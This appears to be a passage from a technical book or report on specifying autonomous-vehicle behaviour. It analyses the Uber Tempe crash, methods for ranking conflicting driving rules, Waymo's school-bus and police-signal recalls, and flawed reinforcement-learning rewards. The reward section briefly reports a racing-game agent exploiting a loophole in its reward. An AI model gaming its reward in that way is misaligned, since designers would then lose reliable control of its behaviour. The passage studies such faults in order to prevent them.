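Braking would also have slightly delayed the vehicle's arrival, so it would have slowed by about 4.2 m/s by the time it reached her. The next table gives the impact speed if braking starts at different points in the log. The last column uses the higher jerk limit that Uber adopted after the crash, with the same maximum deceleration of 7 m/s².

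| Braking starts | Event in the log | Speed at impact, jerk limit 5 m/s³ | Speed at impact, jerk limit 20 m/s³ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 s before | Suppression ends | 19.9 m/s | 19.6 m/s |
| 1.2 s before | Software recognises an emergency | 15.8 m/s | 10.6 m/s |
| 1.5 s before | Herzberg is partly in the lane | 13.0 m/s | 5.3 m/s |
| 2.5 s before | Software predicts a bicycle in the next lane | Stops 8 m short | Stops 18 m short |

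Under the original limits, the vehicle needed 42 metres to stop, so it would have had to start braking at least 2.1 seconds before the impact. At that point the software still expected Herzberg to stay in the next lane. Better emergency rules could have made the collision much less severe, but avoiding it comfortably would have required a better prediction of her path.

The vehicle might not have needed to stop to avoid hitting Herzberg. Police investigators calculated that she needed to walk only another 2.1 feet (0.64 metres) to get clear (Macrae, 2022, *Learning from the Failure of Autonomous and Intelligent Systems*), which would take about 0.4 seconds at 1.5 m/s. Braking from 1.2 seconds before the impact would have delayed the vehicle by only 0.1 seconds under the original jerk limit and 0.3 seconds under the later one. Braking from 1.5 seconds before the impact under the later limit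 would have delayed it by almost 0.8 seconds, probably long enough for her to get past.

### Why Uber withheld the brakes

Uber told investigators that it had introduced action suppression because false alarms could make the vehicle brake or swerve violently. This was a reasonable concern. Uber's vehicles had been in 37 crashes and other incidents in autonomous mode in the previous year and a half, and in 25 of them another vehicle had hit Uber's from behind. Unexpected braking may have contributed to some of these, though drivers also run into cars that are driving normally. The NTSB accepted that briefly suppressing action could make technical sense in a system still under development.

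Uber's jerk limit already gave some protection against false alarms. If the software had started braking at once and found half a second later that the hazard was false, the vehicle would have lost only about 0.6 m/s and reached a braking level of 2.5 m/s², which is gentle. The software could have checked the hazard during the first part of the second, while the braking force was building up. With suppression, the force could start to build up only after the check had finished.

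The reason for withholding the brakes also weakened during that second. By the third stage, the software had checked the hazard for a second and still predicted a collision. A false alarm was still possible, but the chance of one would have had to be much higher to justify doing almost nothing.

### The operator and the Volvo brakes

Uber relied on the operator to deal with emergencies, but its software did not alert her when suppression began. IEEE Spectrum's *NTSB Investigation Into Deadly Uber Self-Driving Car Crash Reveals Lax Attitude* describes the system as alerting the driver at that moment, but according to the NTSB, the alert came a second later, 0.2 seconds before impact. Even an immediate alert would have come too late for most people to react and brake, so the operator had to notice the danger herself.

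The operator's phone was streaming a television show throughout the trip, and she spent about five of the last six seconds before the crash looking down towards where she had put it. She had looked down 23 times in the previous three minutes. The NTSB estimated that an attentive operator would have had two to four seconds to see Herzberg and start to respond, and would probably have avoided the crash or reduced its severity. In a re-enactment at the same time of night, a police officer driving slowly towards the scene could see a colleague with a bicycle from 194 metres away.

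People who spend long periods supervising a machine that seldom fails become less attentive, an effect known as automation complacency. This operator had completed the route 73 times in autonomous mode. Uber had also reduced the crew from two people to one about five months before the crash, after introducing a tablet that made it easier to record events. The company had cameras pointing at its operators but rarely reviewed the recordings. When it did, it found that 18 operators had broken its phone policy in less than a year.

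The Volvo's own warning and emergency braking system could detect pedestrians and cyclists, but it switched off whenever Uber's ADS was driving. Uber and Volvo said this was because the two sets of radar used the same frequencies and could interfere with each other, and because the brake unit had no rule for choosing between two braking commands. These were real engineering problems, but Uber's replacement was in some respects less capable than Volvo's system.

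Volvo later simulated the crash with 20 variations in how Herzberg walked. Its system would have warned the driver 2.5 seconds before the impact and started braking 1.4 seconds before it. Even if the driver did not respond, the vehicle slowed enough for her to get past in 17 variations and hit her at less than 10 mph in the other three. Volvo assumed that its sensors worked perfectly, so the result is somewhat optimistic. However, Thatcham Research, a British vehicle-testing organisation, reproduced the crash on a closed course with a moving dummy and a bicycle. A standard XC90 either avoided the dummy or slowed significantly before hitting it.

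### What the Board and the courts decided

The NTSB found that the probable cause was the operator's failure to monitor the road and the ADS while distracted by her phone throughout the trip. It listed three contributing failures by Uber, all of which it attributed to the company's inadequate safety culture: inadequate assessment of safety risks, ineffective oversight of operators, and a lack of adequate measures against automation complacency. Uber had no safety division, formal safety plan or dedicated safety manager at the time. Herzberg's crossing outside a crosswalk while impaired by drugs and weak oversight by Arizona's transport department also contributed.

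The statement of probable cause does not name the braking rules or the prediction software, but the NTSB criticised both in its findings. It concluded that Uber had not adequately managed the risk from software that could not classify Herzberg or predict her path, and that not braking when a crash was unavoidable had made testing more dangerous. The investigators concentrated on the safeguards against software mistakes, which suits a test vehicle because everyone involved expected such mistakes. For someone writing the specification, the evidence also raises the question of whether the rules themselves were right, since a vehicle with no operator would have followed them with nobody to correct it.

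Uber settled with Herzberg's family in April 2018, according to *Criminal Liability in AI-Enabled Autonomous Vehicles* (2025). Prosecutors decided in 2019 that the company was not criminally liable, according to *What's my role?* (Ryan et al., 2024). The operator, Rafaela Vasquez, originally faced a charge of negligent homicide. In July 2023 she pleaded guilty to endangerment and received three years of supervised probation, LAist reported. The conviction could become a misdemeanor if she completed probation, according to ABC15's *Backup driver in self driving Uber that killed woman pleads guilty*.

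### Uber's repairs and the replay

Uber stopped testing on public roads the day after the crash and resumed on December 20, 2018, on a one-mile loop in Pittsburgh at no more than 25 mph. By then it had changed most of the rules that mattered in Tempe:

- The software kept an object's earlier positions when its class changed.
- It could assign a pedestrian the goal of crossing away from a crosswalk.
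- It no longer suppressed braking in an emergency, and it braked to reduce the severity of a collision even if it could not prevent one.
- The jerk limit rose from 5 to 20 m/s³, which cut the time needed to reach 7 m/s² from 1.4 seconds to 0.35.
- Volvo's emergency braking stayed on, after Uber changed its radar frequencies and worked with Volvo to decide which system took priority.

Uber also put a second person back in the vehicle and installed a camera that sounded a chime when the driver looked away for several seconds.

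At the NTSB's request, Uber replayed the sensor data from the crash through its September 2018 software. According to the NTSB, Uber reported that the new version would have recognised Herzberg as a pedestrian at about 88 metres, 4.5 seconds before the original impact, and predicted that she would cross. It would have started braking more than 4 seconds before the impact and avoided her. With about 80 metres available, stopping from 20 m/s requires a deceleration of only 2.5 m/s².

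The replay is good evidence that the sensors had captured enough information to prevent the crash, but weaker evidence for the individual repairs. The new version also contained other changes, and because it classified Herzberg correctly and braked early, the replay did not test how the software would respond to a change of class or a late emergency. A more informative test would have kept the original sequence of wrong classes and changed one rule at a time, much as Feng and colleagues did with the red truck on the roundabout. Uber had also studied this crash closely before the replay, so the result provides little evidence of how the software would handle other unusual pedestrians.

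Uber reported no increase in false alarms after removing suppression, but it had tested this only at up to 25 mph, not at the vehicle's old speed. At 25 mph, even the original limits would stop the vehicle in about 16 metres, compared with 42 metres at 45 mph, so fewer situations become emergencies. A one-mile loop also contains fewer odd shadows and objects than a city. Another developer later acquired Uber's self-driving division, according to the NTSB's *Investigative Outcomes and Recommendations*.

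### Which parts were specification failures

The crash was only partly a specification failure, because the vehicle also misperceived the scene. It detected Herzberg in good time but repeatedly misclassified her. The software then appears to have followed its rules, several of which were wrong.

| Rule | Kind of gap |
|---|---|
| Discard the tracking history when the class changes | Wrong assumption |
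| Treat "other" objects as static | Wrong assumption |
| Give pedestrians no goal away from a crosswalk | Missing case |
| Withhold braking for one second in an emergency | Wrong threshold |
| Do not brake fully if a collision is unavoidable | Wrong fallback |

It is harder to tell whether the misclassification itself was a perception error or a specification failure. Ryan et al. describe a classifier that failed to consistently recognise a pedestrian with a bicycle, which is a perception error. IEEE Spectrum reported that the software could not class anyone as a pedestrian unless they were near a crosswalk, which would be a specification failure. The NTSB's final report leaves some room for both readings. It attributes the missing classification partly to the absence of a crosswalk, but it also describes how the software handled pedestrians it had identified away from crosswalks, which makes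 a perception error more likely.

Correct classification might have prevented the crash even under the old rules, because the software could predict a crossing from the steady movement of a recognised pedestrian. Keeping the tracking history might also have prevented it, even with the wrong classes. Both the perception error and the specification failure therefore mattered, but the specification failure was less excusable. Engineers can design software to keep an object's tracking history even when the object is misclassified, but they cannot guarantee that a classifier will always be right, especially during development.

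Neither the operator's use of her phone nor Uber's failure to check its recordings was a specification failure. The decision to rely on her is a mixed case. Uber's engineers wanted the operator and the software together to avoid collisions, but they specified software that would neither brake in an emergency nor tell the operator that she needed to. A defender of Uber could still say that the software did what the engineers wanted, which was to leave emergencies to a human. Switching off the Volvo system was also a design decision, and the mistake was to go ahead without an equally capable replacement.

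The rule against braking to soften a collision is the hardest to defend, but it probably made almost no difference in Tempe. It took effect only 0.2 seconds before the impact, when full permitted braking would have slowed the vehicle by about 0.1 m/s. The prediction rules mattered far more because they let more than four seconds pass before the software recognised any danger. Fixing only the emergency braking would have corrected the most obvious error, but the vehicle still could not have stopped in time.

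## Deciding which rule wins when rules conflict

Uber and Volvo switched off the XC90's own emergency braking partly because its brake unit had no rule for choosing between two commands. Driving rules also conflict, and much more often. When a van stops beside a solid line, a car behind it may be unable to keep moving while staying in its lane and leaving a safe gap, so somebody has to decide in advance which rule the car should break.

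Designers can add up weighted penalties, rank the rules strictly, or rank some pairs of rules and leave others open. All three methods need a measure of how badly each option breaks each rule. *Liability, Ethics, and Culture-Aware Behavior Specification using Rulebooks* (Censi, Slutsky and colleagues, 2019) defines a rule as a function that provides this measure. It gives every possible outcome a score, which is zero for full compliance and higher for worse violations. An outcome includes the movements of the car and everyone else in the scene. The researchers worked at nuTonomy, which used the approach in its self-driving cars.

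How designers score violations of a rule affects what a car does once it has to break that rule. Suppose a speed limit rule scores 0 if the car always stays below 45 km/h and 1 otherwise. If the car has to exceed the limit briefly, slowing down again doesn't improve its score. If the score is instead the time spent above the limit, the car returns to a legal speed as soon as it can. Multiplying that time by the excess speed also makes the car exceed the limit by less. Censi and colleagues never label an outcome infeasible, because the car still has to choose the least bad outcome when every available one is terrible.

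### A stopped van and a solid line

Suppose a van has stopped partly in the lane beside a solid line, the oncoming lane is empty, and the van's driver will be back in a minute. The car behind should leave a gap of 70 centimetres, the minimum Autoware sets for parked cars and trucks. It has three options, with invented scores:

| Option | Waiting | Time over the line | Shortfall in the gap |
|---|---|---|---|
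| Wait behind the van | 60 s | 0 s | 0 cm |
| Squeeze past within the lane | 0 s | 0 s | 40 cm |
| Cross the line | 0 s | 4 s | 0 cm |

A weighted sum multiplies each score $r_i$ by a weight $w_i$ and picks the option $x$ with the lowest total:

$$J(x) = \sum_i w_i\, r_i(x)$$

If the weights are 1 per second of waiting, 10 per second over the line and 2 per centimetre of shortfall, the penalty is 60 for waiting, 80 for squeezing past and 40 for crossing the line, so the car crosses. If the van's driver were due back in 30 seconds, the penalty for waiting would fall to 30 and the car would wait, roughly as many patient drivers would.

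The weakness of a weighted sum is that enough of a minor violation outweighs a serious one. Suppose oncoming traffic prevents the car from crossing, and the lane is so narrow that squeezing past would leave no gap. The 70-centimetre shortfall adds a penalty of 140, so if the car expects to wait longer than 140 seconds, scraping the van has the lowest total penalty. Raising the weight on the gap only increases the expected wait at which this happens.

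A strict ranking, which mathematicians call lexicographic order, prevents that. The car compares its options on the most important rule and moves to the next rule only to break a tie, just as a dictionary sorts words by their second letter only when their first letters match. Suppose the designers rank keeping the gap first, not crossing the line second and not waiting third. Squeezing past would break the first rule and crossing the line would break the second, so the car waits, even if the van stays there all day. If the designers swap the last two rules, the car crosses the line even to save one second.

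Neither ranking produces a car that waits for half a minute but crosses the line for a longer delay. The designers could get this behaviour by rewriting the waiting rule to count only the time beyond 40 seconds and ranking it above the rule against crossing the line. A 30-second wait then scores zero, so the car obeys the line rule and waits. A 60-second wait scores 20, so the car crosses. The weighted sum also switched from waiting to crossing at 40 seconds. The designers still have to decide how much waiting justifies crossing a line, but they now express it as a threshold inside one rule instead of a ratio between two weights.

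The two methods can also give identical results if no violation can exceed a known maximum and violations below a certain size don't matter. Designers can then make the top weight so large that lower-priority penalties never outweigh it, but someone has to check that this still holds whenever the team adds a penalty.

### Rulebooks

Both methods settle every conflict, including ones the designers have no opinion about. Censi and colleagues' alternative is the rulebook, a finite set of rules with a ranking that may contain ties and gaps (a "preorder"). One rule may outrank another, two may have equal rank, or the designers may leave a pair unranked. Outcome $x$ is at least as good as outcome $y$ if

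$$\text{for every rule } r \text{ with } r(x) > r(y), \text{ there is a rule } r' > r \text{ with } r'(x) < r'(y)$$

where $r' > r$ means that $r'$ outranks $r$. In other words, $x$ may be worse than $y$ on some rule only if it is better on a more important one.

One of their examples resembles the stopped-van case. It puts a rule against being blocked at the top, rules for keeping a gap and keeping to the lane below that, and a preference for a short path at the bottom. Waiting behind the van is the worst option because it breaks the top rule. Squeezing past leaves a smaller gap than crossing the line but keeps to the lane better, and since neither of those two rules outranks the other, the rulebook permits both manoeuvres. If the designers later rank the gap above the lane, the car must cross the line, and if they choose the reverse, it must squeeze past. A full version would also need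 a rule against collisions above all of these, so that the car never pulls out in front of an oncoming vehicle.

Because some pairs of rules can be left unranked, different people can write different parts of the ranking. Censi and colleagues would ideally have national regulations based on public debate set the important priorities. Developers would then settle the remaining conflicts until the planner had a complete order. The researchers prove that three kinds of change never reverse a preference the rulebook has settled: ranking an unranked pair, merging rules of equal rank, and adding a new rule at the bottom. Adding a rule anywhere else can reverse one. A company could therefore follow local custom in deciding how much room its cars leave, or learn this from data, without overturning a higher-ranked safety rule.

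*Rule-based Optimal Control for Autonomous Driving* (2021) uses rulebooks to rank a vehicle's possible trajectories, drawing the rules from traffic law, local culture and consumer expectations. *An Ontology-based Approach Towards Traceable Behavior Specifications in Automated Driving* (2024) accepts that rulebooks handle a hierarchy of rules while the vehicle is driving, but points out that someone has to document that hierarchy explicitly during design. Otherwise a reviewer can see that the rule about the gap outranks the rule about the line, but not the assumption behind that ranking.

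*Risk-Aware Rulebooks for Multi-Objective Trajectory Evaluation under Uncertainty* (2026) treats the older methods as special cases of a rulebook. A strict ranking is a rulebook in which every rule has its own rank, and a weighted sum is one in which all rules are equally important. "Equally important" is a little misleading, since one weight may be a thousand times another. In Censi and colleagues' version, the trade-off between rules of equal rank isn't set until somebody merges them with a formula, which includes the weights.

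The 2026 paper also extends rulebooks to uncertain outcomes, which are a problem for any strict ranking. If the top rule minimises the probability of a collision, a one-in-a-billion difference in that probability overrides every lower rule. The car behind the van might never pull out, because entering the oncoming lane would always be slightly riskier than standing still. Designers can avoid this by ignoring risks below some threshold, but they then have to choose the threshold.

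### The school bus recall

The van example assumed that the length of the van's stay was known. Real planners rely on predictions, and a priority order that has worked for years can fail when the predictions change. This appears to have happened to Waymo in 2025.

Passing a stopped school bus with its stop arm extended is illegal throughout the United States. Between 2014 and 2023, vehicles struck and killed 36 children near school buses, according to NHTSA figures in Fox 7 Austin's *Austin ISD parents concerned after Waymo cars caught illegally passing school buses*. Waymo's software had to follow this law, but it also included features to avoid impeding "priority vehicles", such as public buses and school buses. Trying not to impede buses is reasonable, since a robotaxi that blocks a bus delays everyone on board.

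In Waymo's vehicles, the aim of yielding to school buses conflicted with the aim of not impeding priority vehicles. According to Waymo's recall report, a vehicle yielding to a school bus could classify itself as impeding the bus, or another priority vehicle, and drive on to get out of the way while the bus still had its red lights flashing or its stop arm out.

The features were older than the fault, which appeared only with the driverless software release of August 20, 2025. That release changed how the software predicted what other road users intended to do. The sequence was as follows:

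| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| Mid-September 2025 | The August release reaches most of the fleet |
| September 22 | First event that Waymo later attributes to the fault |
| October 17 | NHTSA opens an investigation |
| October 30 | Waymo's Field Safety Committee orders a fix outside the normal release schedule |
| November 5 to 17 | Waymo installs the fix on all 3,067 affected systems |
| December 2 | Waymo's Safety Board decides on a recall |
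| December 10 | Waymo files the recall report |

In the September 22 event, a Waymo vehicle slowed to 5 mph for a school bus, then carried on before the stop arm had retracted. Waymo found the event through its own monitoring. A news report led NHTSA to an event in Atlanta on the same date, which may or may not be the same one. According to NHTSA's *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus* (2025), the Atlanta vehicle came out of a side street and stopped, then drove round the front of the bus, close to children getting off, and turned left past the stop arm. The agency thought there had very likely been other cases, because the fleet was driving about two million miles a week.

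Waymo's engineers identified the fault in October while analysing a rise in the rate of such events. It caused no collisions. Waymo also argued that the vehicles remained fully able to detect and avoid pedestrians as they passed the buses. That ability lowers the risk to a child in plain view, but a stop arm also protects a child hidden in front of the bus.

### How a new prediction can reverse a decision

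A car can drive past a stopped school bus even though nobody has changed the priority of its rules, as an example with invented numbers shows. Suppose the planner assigns a penalty of 100 to blocking a priority vehicle and 60 to passing a school bus with its stop arm out. Let *q* be the predicted probability that the bus driver wants to move and the car is in the way. Staying put then has an expected penalty of 100*q*, and driving on has a penalty of 60, so the car drives on whenever *q* is above 60%.

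| | Old prediction | New prediction |
|---|---|---|
| Probability that the car is blocking the bus | 10% | 70% |
| Cost of staying | 10 | 70 |
| Cost of driving on | 60 | 60 |
| Decision | Stay | Drive on |

The weights are obviously wrong when written side by side, because no delay to a bus justifies passing its stop arm. But if the old software never put *q* above 30% for a school bus, the car would stop correctly every time, and no test of its behaviour would reveal the error. The two penalties might also belong to different features, written years apart by people who never compared them.

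The new prediction could even be better on average. Suppose engineers test both versions on 950 city buses at stops and 50 school buses with their arms out. The old version correctly predicts whether the bus is about to move for 80% of the city buses and all the school buses, or 810 out of 1,000. The new one is right for 92% of the city buses and 90% of the school buses, or 919. The engineers would have good reason to release it. But it wrongly predicts that five school buses are about to move, and if *q* is 70% for those five, the car will drive past all of them.

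The engineers could fix this in several ways. Restoring the old prediction would make the car stop again but leave the bad weights in place, so the next update could cause the same failure. Raising the penalty for passing the bus from 60 to 110 would be enough for one blocked vehicle, since the penalty for staying would be at most 100. But if a city bus were also waiting behind the car, the penalty for staying could reach 200, and the car might still drive on. Ranking the duty to obey the stop arm strictly above the duty not to block others would work for any value of *q* and any number of vehicles.

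Waymo's description of its remedy is closest to the strict ranking. The new software "does not prioritize moving to avoid impeding vehicles" over staying stopped for a school bus with its lights flashing or its stop arm out. Waymo did not disclose whether the software uses weights or a ranking, or what had been wrong with the predictions. Changing the priority was still the right repair, because predictions will sometimes be wrong and the car should stay stopped even then.

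A strict ranking does cause a problem if a fire engine comes up behind a car that has stopped for a bus. A rule that penalises any movement would keep the car in the fire engine's way, whereas a rule that penalises only passing the bus would still let the car pull over towards the kerb.

### Why the counts differ

Waymo linked 12 citations to the fault, all for events between September 25 and November 14. The Austin Independent School District, whose buses carry cameras to catch illegal passing, counted 19 violations by Waymo vehicles. Fox 7 Austin's *Austin ISD captures multiple school bus violations involving Waymo vehicles* dates these violations from August 19, the first day of school, to November 14.

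The citations that Waymo attributed to this fault therefore exclude at least seven of Austin's violations. Austin's period begins almost a month before the August release reached most vehicles, so the early cases may have had another cause. The same is true of Atlanta, where Education Week (2026) reported nine violations since May 2025. Waymo's recall report explains one reason its vehicles passed school buses, but there were probably others.

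Austin ISD soon concluded that the fix had failed. Its lawyers wrote in a November 20 letter, *Continuing Violations of Texas Transportation Code § 545.066 and Austin City Code* (2025), that five of the 19 violations had happened after November 5, when Waymo had assured them that updates were in place. In one of the 19, a student had just crossed in front of the vehicle and was still in the road when it drove past the bus. The district demanded that Waymo stop operating from 5:20 to 9:30 a.m. and from 3 to 7 p.m. until it could guarantee compliance.

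Those five violations are weak evidence against the fix, because Waymo installed it between November 5 and November 17, and the vehicles involved may still have been running the old software. The violations do suggest that Waymo's assurance was premature. Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* reports that Waymo declined to suspend service around schools and said it believed the update had made its vehicles better than human drivers in these situations.

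Later violations are harder to explain away. One occurred on December 1, two weeks after Waymo finished the update, according to Fox Business' *US investigating Waymo after footage captures self-driving cars illegally moving past school buses in Texas*. Fox 7 Austin lists others on December 11, 13 and 19 and January 12, which brought the district's count to 24. The January 12 violation had a different cause. A remote assistance agent had wrongly told the vehicle that the bus had no active signals. NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026) mentions one more on January 14, involving a bus on a special-needs route. The district issued 25 tickets between August and early March, according to The Texas Tribune (2026).

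Before the fix was complete, Austin recorded about 1.5 violations a week. Afterwards it recorded six in just over eight weeks, which included the winter holidays, and apparently none between mid-January and early March. The rate probably fell, though the numbers are small and Waymo's mileage near school buses may have changed.

Travis Pickford, assistant chief of the district's police, pointed out that about 98% of human drivers ticketed in the first semester for passing a school bus did not get a second ticket, whereas Waymo kept getting them. "The Waymos were not learning," he told The Texas Tribune. The comparison is partly unfair, because Waymo is the registered owner of a whole fleet, which meets far more school buses than one person does. But he was right that a ticket doesn't change how a driverless car drives until engineers change the software.

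A fairer comparison would use violations per encounter with a stopped school bus. In *Information Request ID PE25013-1* (2025), sent on December 3, NHTSA asked Waymo how many such encounters each vehicle had had, and what criteria the software or a remote assistant uses to decide that a vehicle may pass a stopped school bus. The answers would tell outsiders much more about the priority order than the recall report does.

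NHTSA has since opened a recall query, which examines whether a recall's remedy was adequate. Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026) reports that the query covers 2,895 vehicles and that most of the incidents NHTSA identified happened after the fix was complete. Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the Software Fix* (2026) reports that the agency is keeping the total number of incidents confidential, and quotes Waymo as saying it has received no citations since March.

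Most of the incidents could fall after the fix even if each encounter had become much safer, because the faulty release was in wide use for about two months, while almost a year passed between the fix and the query. But the later incidents show that correcting one priority did not stop Waymo's vehicles from passing school buses. NHTSA has not yet established whether the same conflict recurred or the vehicles failed to recognise the buses' signals.

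### When a police officer overrides the traffic light

Nobody disputes that a police officer directing traffic by hand overrides the traffic signal. Waymo nevertheless filed a recall on November 19, 2026, over intersections where police direct traffic, along with another over closed freeway lanes. Rivers (2026), in *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*, describes the intersection problem as a failure to stay stopped for police hand signals and gives the total as 4,488 vehicles, apparently the entire fleet.

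The recall followed a collision involving a Waymo vehicle that had followed an officer's directions before something temporarily obstructed the officer, according to Claims Journal's *Waymo Recalls Self-Driving Cars Over Closed Freeway Lanes, Manual Traffic Control* (2026). Waymo had finished updating its software on November 6, about two weeks before it filed the recall. The general problem was older. The Texas Tribune reported in March that Austin's log of 230 issues with self-driving cars since 2023 included cases in which the cars ignored police officers' directions.

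Waymo has not explained exactly what its software did after the officer was hidden from view, but a correct ranking could still produce this kind of failure. Suppose the software ranks obeying an officer above obeying a traffic light, and an officer holds up a hand while the light is green. The car stays stopped. A truck then hides the officer. If the software counts an instruction only while it can see the person giving it, neither staying nor driving now breaks the higher rule, so the software follows the lower one and the car drives off on the green light.

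The specification therefore has to define how long an instruction lasts. If the instruction lapses as soon as the officer disappears from view, the car may drive into traffic that the officer has just waved through. If it never lapses, the car may sit at a green light long after the officer has left. A fixed time limit would be simple but arbitrary. It would be better for the car to keep following the instruction until it detects a new signal, or has good evidence that the officer has left and that other drivers are obeying the lights again.

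Hogan, in *Waymo Is Recalling Its Robotaxis Because They're Not Great At Dealing With Human Instructions*, raises two further problems. The first is that somebody who is not a police officer might wave the car through a red light. The car could reasonably obey almost anyone who signals it to stop but require clear signs of authority before obeying a signal to go, since an unnecessary stop usually does less harm than running a red light. The second problem is that any passer-by could then hold up a robotaxi by raising a hand.

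An officer might also direct the car onto a highway outside its operational design domain, and the right response is then less obvious. Refusing to move could block an emergency scene, but obeying would take the car onto a road it isn't approved to use. The car could pull over and ask for remote assistance, but only if the specification covers conflicts between a legal order and the system's limits.

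### Ranking harm to people

Some designers also rank harms, in case a collision becomes unavoidable. In 2017, an ethics commission set up by Germany's transport ministry published 20 rules for automated driving. The rules put human life above animals and property, and forbid software to choose between people by age, sex, or physical or mental condition. They also forbid offsetting one victim against another, but allow programming that generally reduces the number of injuries. The commission held that real dilemmas between one life and another depend too much on circumstances to be standardised.

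Censi and colleagues propose a simple measure for such cases, the kinetic energy that a collision transfers to human bodies. A car that minimises this energy will avoid hitting people if it can and otherwise slow down as much as possible. The measure is compatible with the German ban on considering personal characteristics, but it doesn't account for frail people being injured more by the same impact.

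Their ranking by liability is more troubling. They score collisions that would be the car's fault separately from collisions that others cause, and rank the rule against at-fault collisions higher. In their example, the car cannot avoid a crash and hits an obstacle in its own lane instead of swerving into an oncoming vehicle. They also simulated an unavoidable collision, and the car took a different path depending on whether the two rules ranked equally or the at-fault rule came first. Avoiding a swerve into oncoming traffic is sensible, but a strict ranking would also make the car choose a fatal crash that was someone else's fault over a slight scrape that was its own.

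Some planners instead distribute risk among road users. For each path the car could take, they multiply each road user's estimated probability of a collision by the likely severity of the injury, then combine the results according to some principle of fairness. Suppose a car is overtaking a cyclist. A path close to the cyclist gives the cyclist a risk of 6 and the car's passenger a risk of 1, in invented units, while a path nearer the oncoming lane gives each of them a risk of 4. Minimising the total risk favours the path close to the cyclist, with a total of 7 rather than 8. Protecting whoever is worst off favours the other path, because the highest individual risk is 4 rather than 6.

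Critics of crash dilemmas think that cases like the cyclist matter far more than a choice between two victims. The dilemmas assume that the car knows who will be hit on each path and how badly, and that it can steer precisely enough to choose between them. In the last second before a crash, a real car has poor estimates and little control, and braking hard in its lane is usually the best it can do. Censi and colleagues partly disagree, and call trolley problems "something to solve in a split second". They are right that the software will do something in an unavoidable crash whether or not anyone has specified it. But in Tempe, at the flooded road in San Antonio and beside the school buses in Austin, the car did not have to choose whom to hurt. It could have stopped in time in each case if its designers had put the right rules in the right order or made better predictions. Every car that overtakes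 a cyclist, however, has to divide the risk between the cyclist and its own passengers.

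## Specifying behaviour through rewards and examples

Engineers who cannot say how much room a car should leave a cyclist can let software learn it from human drivers. In imitation learning, they train a neural network to reproduce recorded human driving. In reinforcement learning, they let the network drive, usually in simulation, and score the results with a formula called the reward. Waymo and Nvidia both combine the two methods. The recordings and the reward then determine much of the behaviour that written rules would otherwise specify, and either can leave out part of what people want.

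### Copying human drivers

Imitation training reduces the difference between the network's output and what the recorded driver did. Nvidia's Alpamayo, a driving model that takes in camera images and text, shows how literal this is. According to *Pruning Autonomous Driving VLAs* (2026), training blends a recorded action *a* with random noise $\epsilon$:

$$z_t = (1-t)\,\epsilon + t\,a$$

The blend runs from pure noise $\epsilon$ at $t = 0$ to the recorded action $a$ at $t = 1$. Given the blend and the scene, the network is trained to output $a - \epsilon$, the direction from the noise to the action. On the road, it starts from noise and repeatedly moves in the direction it outputs until it has a path. The recorded action is the only information about good driving in the training target, so a red light affects the target only if it changed what the driver did.

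A network trained on recordings of human drivers therefore learns their habits along with their skill. If a third of the recorded drivers roll through a stop sign, a network that reproduces the data faithfully will roll through it about a third of the time. Tesla once had to specify its rolling stops explicitly, using seven conditions, but a network can learn the same habit without anybody deciding that it should. Developers can delete recordings of such behaviour, but they then need a rule for choosing which ones to delete.

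A network trained to copy human drivers can fail on rare events because they barely affect its overall match rate. Suppose one clip in 100,000 shows a stopped school bus with its arm out. A network that drives past every such bus and is otherwise perfect still matches the human driver in 99.999% of clips. Giving rare clips more weight in training helps, but only with events that somebody has thought of.

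A network can also learn the right action for the wrong reason. *Old-School Planners Drive (Sometimes) Better Than Learned Ones* (Look, 2026) notes that earlier studies found that learned planners copy the driver's previous action. A car waiting at a red light was also standing still a moment earlier, so "stay still if you are already still" fits most of the recording as well as "wait for green" does. The two rules lead to different actions only when the light changes or when the car approaches a red light at speed.

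### Eight checks for a reward

In reinforcement learning, the software receives a numerical reward after each step and is trained to maximise the expected total. It can practise situations that are missing from recordings of human driving and may end up driving better than people do. But the training doesn't account for anything the reward leaves out.

Knox, Allievi and colleagues (2021), in *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving*, reviewed 19 papers that used reinforcement learning for driving. They studied ten closely, mostly with help from the papers' authors, and developed eight checks for faults in a reward. A reward that fails any of the first four checks has a fault, while failing any of the last four is a warning.

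| Check | Result |
|---|---|
| Does the reward pay for a style of driving instead of an outcome? | 13 of 19 clearly did, and 2 arguably did |
| Does it rank journeys as people would? | 7 of 9 scored a crash above staying parked |
| How much risk does it accept? | All 9 accepted more than a drunk teenage driver poses |
| Has the trained software found a loophole? | One racing-game car hugged the middle of the track because its reward paid for that |
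| Does it omit an outcome people care about? | No count; passenger comfort is an example |
| Does it count an outcome twice? | No count; a collision penalty can overlap with repair costs |
| Did the designers tune it by trial and error? | All 8 teams that described their process had done so |
| Did they publish the whole problem? | 1 of 10 did |

Rewarding a style of driving is called reward shaping. It speeds up learning, because software rewarded only on arrival may practise for a long time before it arrives. But the reward function in one paper penalised every lane change, which would discourage a car from moving away from an erratic pedestrian. Some methods add shaping rewards without changing which driving is best, but none of the eight closely studied papers with shaping described using one.

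For the second check, Knox and colleagues compared a car that never leaves its parking space with one that drives well until it crashes halfway. The best-known reward that failed this check comes from the 2017 paper on CARLA, a widely used driving simulator. It gives 1 point per metre of progress and, as Knox and colleagues describe it, deducts 0.00002 points for a total wreck. A car that crashes halfway along a one-kilometre route scores 501 points, compared with none for a car that stays parked.

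That comparison makes the reward look slightly worse than it is. A crash ends the drive and forfeits the other 500 metres, so the software still has a strong incentive to avoid crashes if it can, but it has no incentive to stay parked when it can't drive safely. Also, one of the seven failing rewards was for a racing game, where real-world safety standards don't apply.

### The crash rate at which parking is just as good

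The third check uses a gamble. Let *p* be the probability that a trip succeeds, and let *G* be the total reward for each outcome. Driving and parking are equally good when

$$G_{parked} = p\,G_{success} + (1-p)\,G_{crash}$$

One of the two rewards that passed the second check comes from a 2018 paper by Isele and colleagues and is used to train a car to cross a junction. The car receives −0.01 for every 0.2-second step, −10 for a collision and +1 for reaching the other side. Knox and colleagues assume that a crossing takes 4 seconds (20 steps) and that a car that never moves reaches the time limit after 20 seconds (100 steps).

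| Outcome | Time | Collision | Arrival | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Crosses safely | −0.2 | 0 | +1 | 0.8 |
| Crashes halfway | −0.1 | −10 | 0 | −10.1 |
| Never moves | −1 | 0 | 0 | −1 |

Solving for *p* gives

$$p = \frac{-1-(-10.1)}{0.8-(-10.1)} = \frac{9.1}{10.9} \approx 0.835$$

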